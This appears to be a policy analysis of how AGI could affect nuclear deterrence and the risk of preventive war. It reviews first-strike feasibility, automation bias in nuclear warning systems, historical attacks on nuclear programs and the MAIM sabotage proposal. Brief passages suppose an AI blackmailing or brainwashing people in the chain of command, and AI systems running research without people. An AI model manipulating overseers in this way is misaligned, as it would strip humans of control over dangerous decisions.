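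Even good detection would not be enough for a first strike. A launcher driving at 60 kilometers an hour could move 20 kilometers during a missile's 20-minute flight, so an attacker would have to track every launcher continuously and keep sending new positions to its weapons. Horowitz points out that underwater tracking drones would have to stay quiet and run for long periods on limited power, and that physics makes it hard for them to communicate. He accepts that the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications all improved faster than most experts expect, which is the kind of change that Pruet and colleagues describe.

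The attacker would also have to destroy everything at about the same time, including submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and any hidden stores of weapons. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per target, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that something survived. The attempts might not be independent, though, because one discovery that exposed every submarine would improve the odds against all of them, and one hidden flaw could ruin the whole attack.

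No one could learn which of these was true by rehearsing, because a military can test a sensor or a missile but not a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Fearon contrasts this with a national air traffic system, which runs every day and gives its managers a record of what works. AGI might produce better simulations of a first strike, but people would find it hard to judge whether its forecasts were better or badly wrong, and a leader who relied on them would be risking the country's cities.

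The defender could make the attacker's job harder. If it mixed 300 convincing decoys with its 100 real targets, the attacker would have to hit all 400 or guess which were real. Fearon also relays a suggestion from the analyst Andrew Lim that, if AI made submarines easy to detect at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy antisubmarine forces.

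Randomization would help too. If a general privately flips a coin to choose between plans, AGI cannot predict the choice because it lacks the necessary detailed physical information. A commander could choose a missile launcher's patrol routes the same way. An AI that had studied the commander's habits could not then predict the route, but a sensor could still detect the launcher after it moved.

### Why more data may not reveal hidden forces

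In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff was already predicting that by 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface, but analysts still disagree about whether anyone could reliably track a rival's mobile launchers.

The RAND analyst Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that such disappointments follow from the nature of sensor fusion, the problem of combining data from many sensors into one accurate picture. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, sets out Geist's two main reasons.

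Data can be wrong because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has planted false information. To decide which reports to trust, analysts need a theory of how the errors arise, and they can't get that theory from the doubtful data alone. Adding sensors may only produce more data of uncertain quality.

The second reason is computational. Suppose radar and satellites pick up 40 objects, each of which could be a real launcher or a decoy. There are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, and each additional object doubles the number. More data can rule out some combinations but also gives the computer more to reconcile. The answer is useful for a strike only if it arrives before the launchers move, and Geist argues that the computing required for a complete picture grows faster than anyone can supply it.

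Fearon reads Geist as claiming that we can be certain AGI will not solve the sensor fusion problem well enough for a disarming strike. That claim is stronger than the computer science supports. Lin explains that the results from complexity theory concern the worst cases, while a commander might face only easier ones, and that a computer can often find a nearly correct answer with much less work. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that complexity theory sets no practical bound on AI because the theory's results mostly concern fully general solutions to a problem. In the example above, a good program would use information about roads, fuel and past behavior to discard most of the trillion combinations instead of checking them one by one.

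But two features of a first strike support Geist's argument. A nearly correct picture of the defender's forces might be excellent for a conventional battle and still leave out the one submarine that could destroy a dozen cities. The defender would also be making its forces as hard to find as possible, so the attacker could not count on facing an average case.

In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND working paper, Geist and Alvin Moon offer a preliminary framework for identifying limits on AGI, and discuss limits that come from computational complexity and the laws of physics. Other researchers have since tried to build on RAND's work. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* proposes, as a hypothesis, that limits on computation, information and the manipulation of physical objects could become the basis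 for security measures against superintelligence. Such general limits can rule out an all-knowing machine, but they cannot show that a particular submarine will stay hidden.

AI would also help the side that is hiding. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines." According to a review in the journal Insight Turkey, these would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to exploit an enemy's blind spots. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, likewise predicts automated planners that specialize in deception. Lin adds that the defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures in simulations. The side that is hiding has found countermeasures in earlier contests too. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and scattered metal strips to confuse it.

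### Missile defense and other ways to deliver a bomb

An attacker that could not destroy every weapon might try to intercept those that survived. Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defense would be even harder than a disarming strike. Defending a large country would mean stopping missiles that can change course unpredictably, including hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway around the earth in orbit, and the retaliating state could add decoys. If AGI might take over the signals that guide missiles in flight, crews could load the instructions before launch and send nothing afterward, though Fearon admits that this would be dangerous because nobody could recall or redirect the missiles.

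Missile defense is more worrying after a first strike. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and its rival can intercept each one with 90 percent reliability. If all 200 are launched, about 20 get through. If a first strike has already destroyed 190, only 10 remain, and the rival has about a 35 percent chance of stopping them all. That is still a terrible gamble for most governments, but it might tempt one that considered losing the AI race as bad as losing a city, even if neither its first-strike capability nor its missile defense were close to perfect.

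However, a threatened state could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into its rival's territory or sending them into ports on uncrewed submarines. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields. He also cites Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo designed to travel long distances. Russia appears to have pursued such weapons partly because it feared American missile defenses. In 2026 Horowitz noted that analysts still disagreed about whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment.

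These alternatives make it hard to see how a country could ever be sure it was safe from retaliation, but they would make the world more dangerous. A bomb hidden abroad could be stolen or go off by accident. It would also deter a rival only if the rival knew about it, and revealing it would set off a search and probably a crisis. Fearon acknowledges that a race to restore the ability to retaliate could bring new risks as well as heavy costs.

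### Breaking into command systems

An attacker might leave the weapons intact but stop the order to fire from reaching them. Fearon first proposes air-gapping nuclear command systems, or physically separating them from outside networks. Militaries already do this to a large degree and could do it more thoroughly. Governments must still use radio to reach submarines and mobile launchers. For these links, he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold.

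If the codes are truly random, secret and never reused, no amount of computing can break them. That limits the threat from a breakthrough in code-breaking, which Pruet and colleagues list among the advances that could upset deterrence. But an enemy could still steal the tables, and air gaps can fail. Investigators believe that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, entered the plant on a removable drive.

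Fearon also answers that cutting communications would usually disable a nuclear force only temporarily. The attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government, and would face the same problems as in a physical first strike. Malware that damaged the weapons themselves could have longer effects, though he expects most of that damage to be temporary too.

He has no answer to an AI that could identify the people in the chain of command and brainwash or blackmail them, or even the country's leaders. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among anyone's five biggest problems in such a world.

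A state might also lose a protective secret without any theft. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about what people have said or decided from secrets about how the physical world works. A capable AI could rediscover the second kind, just as academic researchers independently found a form of encryption that British intelligence had kept secret for years. If an AI in a rival's data center found a flaw in a submarine's design, the submarine's owner might see no sign of the discovery.

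### The time between an idea and a force

Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for an antisubmarine network, building and deploying the network would take thousands of small decisions. These would bring parts of the government and industry into conflict, and much of the relevant knowledge would be scattered among people with their own reasons for sharing or withholding it. Fearon does not think intelligence alone can remove these obstacles. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the institution absorbs it.

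Delay gives the threatened state time to respond, but it protects some systems better than others. Installing sensors throughout an ocean would take years. A cyberattack doesn't require building a factory, so the gap between discovery and use could be short. Robots that build other robots could also shorten the wait for physical weapons, although the first robots would still have to be built.

Delay also carries a risk. If the lagging state can see that a system under construction will soon expose its submarines, the commitment problem gives it a reason to attack while its own deterrent still works. Fearon's answer depends on whether the state would rather add decoys, move its submarines or change its codes than start a nuclear war, and in most cases it seems likely that it would.

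### Can anyone set limits on superintelligence?

All of these replies rely on human judgments about what humans would find difficult. A superintelligence might discover a method of detection or sabotage that no analyst has imagined, just as people in earlier centuries could not have listed the ways a modern army might defeat them. Fearon concedes that nobody can define superintelligence in a way that specifies what it could do, but he thinks it useful to ask what it could not do. He offers a few loose limits, such as that it could not travel faster than light or reliably predict events that depend on information nobody can collect.

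Fearon uses the term "AGI Calvinball" for arguments that give AGI a new power whenever someone suggests a countermeasure. The name comes from a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. For example, someone proposes that AGI will break into nuclear command networks. When Fearon suggests air gaps, the other person says AGI will be able to control minds. When he suggests smuggling bombs past a perfect missile shield, they say AGI will be able to detect every smuggler.

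Fearon argues that if analysts may assume any capability that physics allows, they cannot compare policies, because no defense would work against such a threat. The only rational course would be to destroy all work on the technology everywhere, by force if necessary. The same assumption undermines the case for racing, because no institution could hold leaders with godlike powers accountable. Citizens would therefore have little reason to trust even their own government to acquire those powers first.

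This shows that assuming unlimited AI capabilities is a poor basis for policy, but it does not prove the assumption false. A government could reasonably think there is a small chance of a breakthrough that defeats every countermeasure. It would have to weigh that chance against the near certainty of disaster in a nuclear war. In the earlier bargaining example, a 10 percent chance of losing everything justified an attack only if the expected losses from war were very small. Even if the leading state's AI had found a way to disarm a rival, the state's leaders would have to rely on the AI's judgment about a plan they could not test and might not understand.

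### When fear is enough

A government could act on a mistaken belief that it is losing its deterrent. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, because few leaders would think the benefits worth the risk. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first. Brundage goes further, writing that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike if it believed, even on incomplete information, that a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear forces.

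A frightened government could attack, but another response is more likely. It can build more weapons and disperse them. It can also adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors report an incoming attack, or give local commanders advance permission to fire. Horowitz worries that faster conventional warfare could push governments toward both policies, because they may fear losing before they have time to decide. Either policy makes the deterrent harder to disarm but also raises the risk of a mistaken launch.

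Horowitz's main conclusion is that a state's confidence in its second strike will shape how much risk it takes with AI. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can leave AI out of early warning and launch procedures, but one that fears losing its forces may accept an unreliable system because it seems faster. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted by automation than the United States, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may reflect its weaker conventional forces. There is little evidence to test this prediction, because militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems.

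If Fearon is right, his technical argument has practical value even when governments hold mistaken beliefs. Governments that understand how hard their forces are to destroy have less reason to put them on hair-trigger alert. Confident claims that AI will soon disarm nuclear powers could have the opposite effect, whether or not they are true.

### Automating nuclear decisions

Computers were part of nuclear systems long before machine learning. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated an American missile attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand." According to most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send out rockets carrying the order to fire.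 Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

AI could make warning systems better at recognizing launches, but there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on. Developers would have to use simulated data, which might differ from reality in ways they did not foresee. An enemy might also hack the system or feed it false signals.

Keeping a person in charge does not fully solve this problem, because people can trust a machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. In one experiment that Horowitz describes, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A future Petrov might be more inclined to believe the computer because it was usually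 right.

Automation could also give leaders more time to think by recognizing a launch, or a false alarm, a few minutes sooner. Horowitz notes that tired or badly trained people make fatal mistakes too, and that militaries have strong reasons to want nuclear systems they can test and control.

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping people involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of such decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect this limit, since a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive. Even if a government keeps its promise, a president who has six minutes and an AI-written summary may formally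 decide while relying almost entirely on the machine.

### A long wait or a fast race

In the 2025 RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which part of AI's development is most dangerous. Kreps thinks it is the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, with partial versions appearing sooner. During that time, states would not know their rivals' capabilities or intentions and would tend to assume the worst. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

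She therefore thinks that faster progress could be safer, provided rivals can observe it. Each side could update its expectations using published test results, the size of training runs and energy use. AGI might also help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. Rival governments could keep their own systems and still agree on common ways to test these forecasts.

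Brundage regards speed as the problem, because AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, before governments had worked out how to keep it stable. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after governments had spent years developing ideas such as mutual assured destruction, talking to each other's militaries and agreeing on ways to reduce misunderstandings. Even the hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up only after the Cuban missile crisis.

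Much of the disagreement is about whether states can race quickly and still be open about their progress. Kreps admits that a state that revealed its progress could lose ground to one that hid it. Brundage expects that governments can estimate how much computing power their rivals have. But he argues that even knowing exactly where the hardware is would not ensure stability, partly because it is hard to verify what the hardware is being used for. If he is right, the signs of progress that Kreps wants rivals to watch may not be enough to make a fast race safe.

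Delaney warns that openness could also backfire if it showed that a rival was further ahead than expected. Brundage's concern about speed seems more serious for nuclear deterrence, because new submarines, decoys and command systems take years to build. Kreps could fairly reply that countries would start building them sooner if they could see what was coming.

In a 2026 analysis, Horowitz suggests that danger may not simply rise or fall with the speed of AI progress. If AI improves quickly, the systems that militaries adopt may be reliable enough to cause fewer accidents. If it improves slowly, militaries may decide that it isn't ready and keep it out of nuclear systems. He thinks the risk is greatest in between, when AI is impressive enough for a military to deploy but still has serious faults. Early success could then lead militaries to trust AI too much. A later accident could make them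 trust it too little, so that officers ignore a good system when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

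## What past preventive attacks and power shifts suggest

The models show when a frightened state would gain by attacking. History gives some idea of how often states in that position attacked and what they achieved. No past case closely matches a race for AGI, and the nearest ones involve nuclear weapons.

### Rising powers and ruling powers

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison uses the name "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Greek historian Thucydides thought the growth of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison lists 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years and finds that 12 ended in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet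 Union in the Cold War, and Germany's rise relative to Britain and France since the 1990s.

Allison tried to include every case. He used standard historical accounts to decide which powers were rising and which were ruling, and he counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people in a year. He does not think war between the United States and China is inevitable, and he studies the four cases that did not end in war for ways to avoid it.

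Critics have objected most to the list of cases. Historians write a lot about rivalries that ended in war and may pay little attention to power shifts that passed peacefully, so a count based on their accounts probably overstates the danger. The choice of cases is also debatable, since the list includes Germany after reunification but omits Japan's economic rise against the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. With so few cases, removing two doubtful wars and adding three peaceful rivalries would lower the share that ended in war from 12 of 16 (75 percent) to 10 of 17 (59 percent).

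The 12 wars also started in different ways, and many were not preventive attacks by a worried ruling power. In 1941 Japan, the rising power in Allison's account, attacked a much stronger United States that had cut off its oil. In 1914 Germany was gaining on Britain, but many German leaders were more afraid of Russia's growth. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Dale Copeland for the claim that fearful states have resorted to preventive war. Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a steep decline. By that argument, the most important rivalry in 1914 was between Germany and Russia, which Allison does not list as a separate case.

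Only two of the 16 rivalries took place after 1945, and both stayed peaceful. That fits the view that nuclear weapons discourage war between great powers, but it is weak evidence. If each rivalry had an even chance of ending in war, both would still stay peaceful a quarter of the time. One of the two, in the 1990s, involved Germany, Britain and France, which were already allies, so the Cold War is the only nuclear-age case that resembles the present one.

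### Do arms races lead to war?

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later blamed the growth of armaments for the First World War, and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts how Britain, France and the United States then failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan in the 1930s and war came anyway, which seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Political scientists have since looked for a pattern in larger sets of cases.

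In 1979, Michael Wallace published the study that started the statistical debate over arms races and war. He examined 99 serious disputes between states from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes between states that had been in an arms race (82 percent) and 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

Critics pointed out that Wallace split the world wars into pairs of countries, so one war could supply several of his 23 cases. They also objected that he measured an arms race by multiplying the two sides' rates of growth in military spending, so a very fast buildup by one state could count as a race. In 1983 Paul Diehl repeated the analysis with different rules and found a much weaker link. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without one. In the 1990s Susan Sample also found that buildups made escalation more likely,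 but less so once states had nuclear weapons.

All of this work also began with disputes, so it would miss any arms race that made both sides too cautious to start a dispute. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) dealt with this by identifying arms races independently of disputes. The study covered strategic rivals, pairs of states that regarded each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. This design could test both whether racing made a dispute less likely to begin and whether it made war more likely.

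They found that arms races increased the likelihood of disputes and of war. Hostility might have caused both the racing and the fighting, so they also used a selection model, which separately estimates how two states get into a dispute and how they get into a war. Arms races still showed no deterrent effect and remained associated with both disputes and war.

Katzke and Futerman cite this study when they write that arms races can cause conflict, and they suggest that a state unable to keep up may try to disrupt its rival's program. The study does not test that explanation. States also arm because they expect a war, and no statistical model can fully separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the weapons. An arms race could also cause war by strengthening politicians in each country who favor confrontation.

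War can remain unlikely even if arms races are strongly associated with it. If an arms race doubled a 1 percent yearly chance of war, the chance over a decade would rise from about 10 percent to about 18 percent.

Gibler and colleagues studied conventional weapons such as ships, guns and soldiers. Much of the spending on AI comes from companies that want to sell it, and that spending would continue even if the two governments were on good terms. Military spending is a better sign of hostile intent than commercial investment in AI, so the historical association between arms races and war may overstate the danger from an AI race.

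### Four decisions about attacking a nuclear program

Decisions about whether to attack a rival's nuclear program are closer to the AGI scenario that worries people. Each government in the table feared what its rival would be able to do later, and no target could have retaliated with nuclear weapons during the period shown.

| Possible attacker and target | Attack? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
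| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Israel destroyed a reactor, and Iraq began a secret enrichment program |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | Yes | The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment program, but estimates of the delay ran from months to about two years |

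From 1945 to 1949, the United States could have used nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation. Some American officers and public figures favored preventive war, or at least threatening it. But the American arsenal was small at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68, the Truman administration's policy review of April 1950, concluded that an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender and that most Americans would find an unprovoked war unacceptable.

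American intelligence also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A government watching a rival's AI laboratories might be just as badly informed about when its lead will end.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* uses the four-year US nuclear monopoly as a precedent for AI and describes its end as Soviet parity. But the Soviet Union tested only one device in 1949 and did not approach parity in weapons for many years. Similarly, a rival might build its first AGI and still be far behind in chips, power supplies and military equipment. A leading country that understood this would have less reason to attack the rival's first system.

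President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would build a nuclear bomb. His administration studied air strikes and sabotage, and in July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, a negotiator in Moscow, find out whether the Soviet Union would accept or join action against China. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. A State Department study had already argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack.

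The attack might also have hit the wrong site. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium from an enrichment plant whose progress they had underestimated. A strike on the suspected plutonium site would not have prevented the test. The feared consequences did not follow, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

The Soviet Union also considered attacking China. After border fighting in 1969, when China already had a small nuclear arsenal, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. Historians disagree about how serious Moscow was, but it did not attack the sites. Still, the border fighting was a limited clash between two nuclear-armed states.

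On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little in response. The attack deprived Saddam Hussein of a possible source of plutonium. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues that the attack made a hesitant Iraq determined to build a weapon. Iraq hid its new program and put far more money and people into enriching uranium. By 1991 it was making progress toward a weapon, but the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the work.

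Defenders of the Osirak attack can answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. No one knows whether it would have had one if the reactor had survived. Israel's 2007 bombing of a reactor that Syria was building in secret is a clearer success. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it rebuilt the reactor.

**Iran.** Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists on June 13, 2025. Nine days later, American bombers and cruise missiles struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel's attack was mostly preventive in the sense used here, because its main purpose was to stop Iran from getting a bomb later, though Israel called it preemptive. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and attacked an American air base in Qatar before a ceasefire on June 24.

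President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the enrichment sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in open conflict again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

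States that attacked chose targets they thought they could hit without suffering intolerable retaliation. The targets could not respond with nuclear weapons, and Iraq and Syria could barely respond at all. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly and China in 1964, although neither had a bomb yet. These cases do not support the idea that a government will automatically attack when a hostile rival approaches a dangerous technology. Attacking the AI program of China or the United States would be an even larger step, because either country could destroy the attacker's cities.

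But nuclear weapons do not protect a state from every kind of attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, although Israel probably had nuclear weapons. In 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones against Russian bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. A state might hope that a cyberattack on an AI laboratory would not provoke nuclear retaliation either. The historical record gives much more reason to expect states to avoid all-out war than to expect them to avoid limited attacks.

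### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Two RAND analysts, Burdette and Demelash (2025), apply this history most directly to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine three scenarios for preventive military action and judge war unlikely, but conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

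Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- **The expected shift in power.** Pressure to attack grows if leaders expect the shift to be large, rapid and lasting.
- **How well an attack would work.** A strike that delays a rival for a month is worth less than one that stops it.
- **What an attack would cost.** This includes the danger of escalation.
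- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A state has more reason to fight now if it expects war later, or expects its stronger rival to make intolerable demands.

The first and third variables correspond roughly to the shift in power and the destructiveness of war in Powell's model. The other two help explain why the United States and Israel made different choices. Israeli leaders saw Iraq as a committed enemy with one vital and vulnerable reactor. American officials in 1964 had poor information about China's program, feared a wider war in Asia, and thought they could deter a nuclear-armed China.

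Burdette and Demelash think the pressure is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever develops it first. Slow adoption by economies and militaries would reduce the pressure, because a lagging state would have time to catch up.

The framework also suggests why preserving a monopoly might be the stronger motive. Before anyone has AGI, a lagging state has to guess whether and when its rival will succeed, and whether the result will be decisive. It would also be attacking the country with the better technology. Once one state has AGI, its government knows that the technology works and can see what it is worth. It may be able to use AGI to find a rival's facilities, plan an attack and limit the damage from retaliation.

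The ranking is open to doubt, though, because a lagging government may have more to lose than a leading one, even if its attack is less likely to work. It may attack to avoid domination by a rival with a monopoly, while a leader that attacks to preserve its monopoly may only be trying to avoid parity.

Which state has the stronger motive to attack depends on both considerations, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a lagging state thinks its rival has a 40 percent chance of reaching AGI, that AGI has a 50 percent chance of being decisive, and that an attack has a 40 percent chance of stopping the project. Its expected benefit from attacking is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8 percent of what it would lose by being dominated. Suppose instead that a state that already has AGI thinks its rival has a 90 percent chance of matching it, and that an attack has a 60 percent chance of preventing this. If losing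 the monopoly is a quarter as bad as being dominated, the leader's expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.25, or about 14 percent on the same scale. If losing the monopoly is only a tenth as bad, the leader's benefit falls to about 5 percent, and the lagging state has the stronger motive.

The expected harm to the attacker from striking a nuclear power could easily outweigh either benefit, so war can remain improbable even if one kind of attack is relatively likely.

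Past cases give mixed support for the ranking. The United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse in 1949 without a war. But Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, was widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East when it attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran. Those attacks seem intended to preserve a regional monopoly. Israel had overwhelming air power in each case, and an AGI leader would probably need a similar sense of superiority to attack China or the United States.

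Clark concludes from the findings about belief that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but that leaving them ignorant would be irresponsible in other ways. He also infers that the future of conflict over AI may depend on whether leaders come to believe in transformative AGI. This overstates the role of belief, because a leader could be convinced that AGI will be transformative and still decide, as Johnson's advisers did about the Chinese bomb, that an attack would fail or not be worth the consequences.

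### What the Cuban missile crisis adds

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over a rival's AI research, but they cite the Cuban missile crisis to show that nuclear danger does not always make governments hold back. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded the missiles' removal, although he knew a confrontation could end in nuclear war.

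The Soviet missiles in Cuba would not have given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach Soviet territory than the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States. If Kennedy was willing to risk nuclear war over this limited shift in the balance of power, a president might risk more to stop a rival from gaining control of superintelligence.

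Kennedy's military chiefs recommended air strikes followed by an invasion, but he chose a blockade, which left time to bargain. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. The crisis shows that a government may accept a serious risk of nuclear war to stop a rival without deciding to start one.

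The Cuban missile crisis also shows how easily such a gamble could have gone wrong. Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that American planners did not know about, so the invasion that the military chiefs wanted might have met a nuclear response. The peaceful outcome depended partly on luck, so it does not prove that leaders can safely take a similar gamble over AI.

Kennedy could use a blockade to stop ships carrying missiles to Cuba, but no equivalent measure could physically stop AI research inside China or the United States. A government could restrict its rival's supply of chips, but the effect might take years, and the rival could keep using the chips it already had. Leaders who wanted quick results might have fewer choices between protest and attack than Kennedy did.

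### From reactors to software

Nuclear programs were good targets because they depended on a few expensive facilities and on material that took years to produce. Even so, bombing nuclear sites often only delayed the programs. Attacking an AI program would be less useful, because copies of a trained model stored elsewhere would survive the destruction of a data center, and engineers could move their work to other computers. How much damage sabotage could do to a large AI program is a separate technical question.

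Theft may matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb, but Soviet scientists still had to obtain uranium and build reactors. A state that steals a finished AI model needs only the computers to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the first country to develop AGI may be less likely to gain a decisive advantage than it seems, partly because of espionage. Easy theft would weaken a lagging state's reason to attack, but a leader that could not protect its models might decide it had to attack its rival's computers to keep its lead.

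A government also knows more clearly what it is trying to prevent when its rival is building a nuclear bomb. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, and enrichment levels show how close a country is to a bomb. There is no comparable sign that a country has reached AGI, and a data center can be training either a military system or a customer-service program. An attacker may therefore wait too long or attack a harmless project.

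The speed of AI progress determines which historical cases are most relevant. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states can probably keep up militarily. The better comparison would then be rivalries between rising and declining powers, which lasted decades and left time for alliances and bargains. If one project could change the balance of power within months, a closer comparison would be the decisions about how to respond to Soviet, Chinese, Iraqi and Iranian nuclear weapons, though even the governments making those decisions had years to consider them.

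## Sabotage threats, reassurance and resilience as ways to avoid war

A government that fears a rival's AI project has less reason to start a war if it can halt the project with a threat, if it believes the rival's promises, or if it expects an attack to fail. Analysts have based proposals on each of these ideas, and some of the proposals conflict. The best-known one would leave data centers open to sabotage, while several of its critics want to protect them.

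### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

The idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think great powers are already in this situation and should work to preserve it.

The argument begins with a state racing for sole control of superintelligence. Every other country is in danger if that state loses control of the system, and at its mercy if it keeps control, so its rivals have reason to stop the project either way.

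According to "Superintelligence Strategy," the clearest danger sign would be an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The paper sets no fixed trigger for sabotage, so a project is at risk as soon as any rival considers it unacceptably dangerous.

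The rival could then choose from increasingly severe responses:

1. **Espionage.** It spies on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers delete code or disable a data center's cooling or power.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centers or the power plants that supply them.
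5. **Broader hostilities.** The rival attacks many data centers or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his coauthors expect this threat to keep the peace because an AI project would be hard to defend. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened. A government that understood this would not bid for a monopoly, because it would expect to fail.

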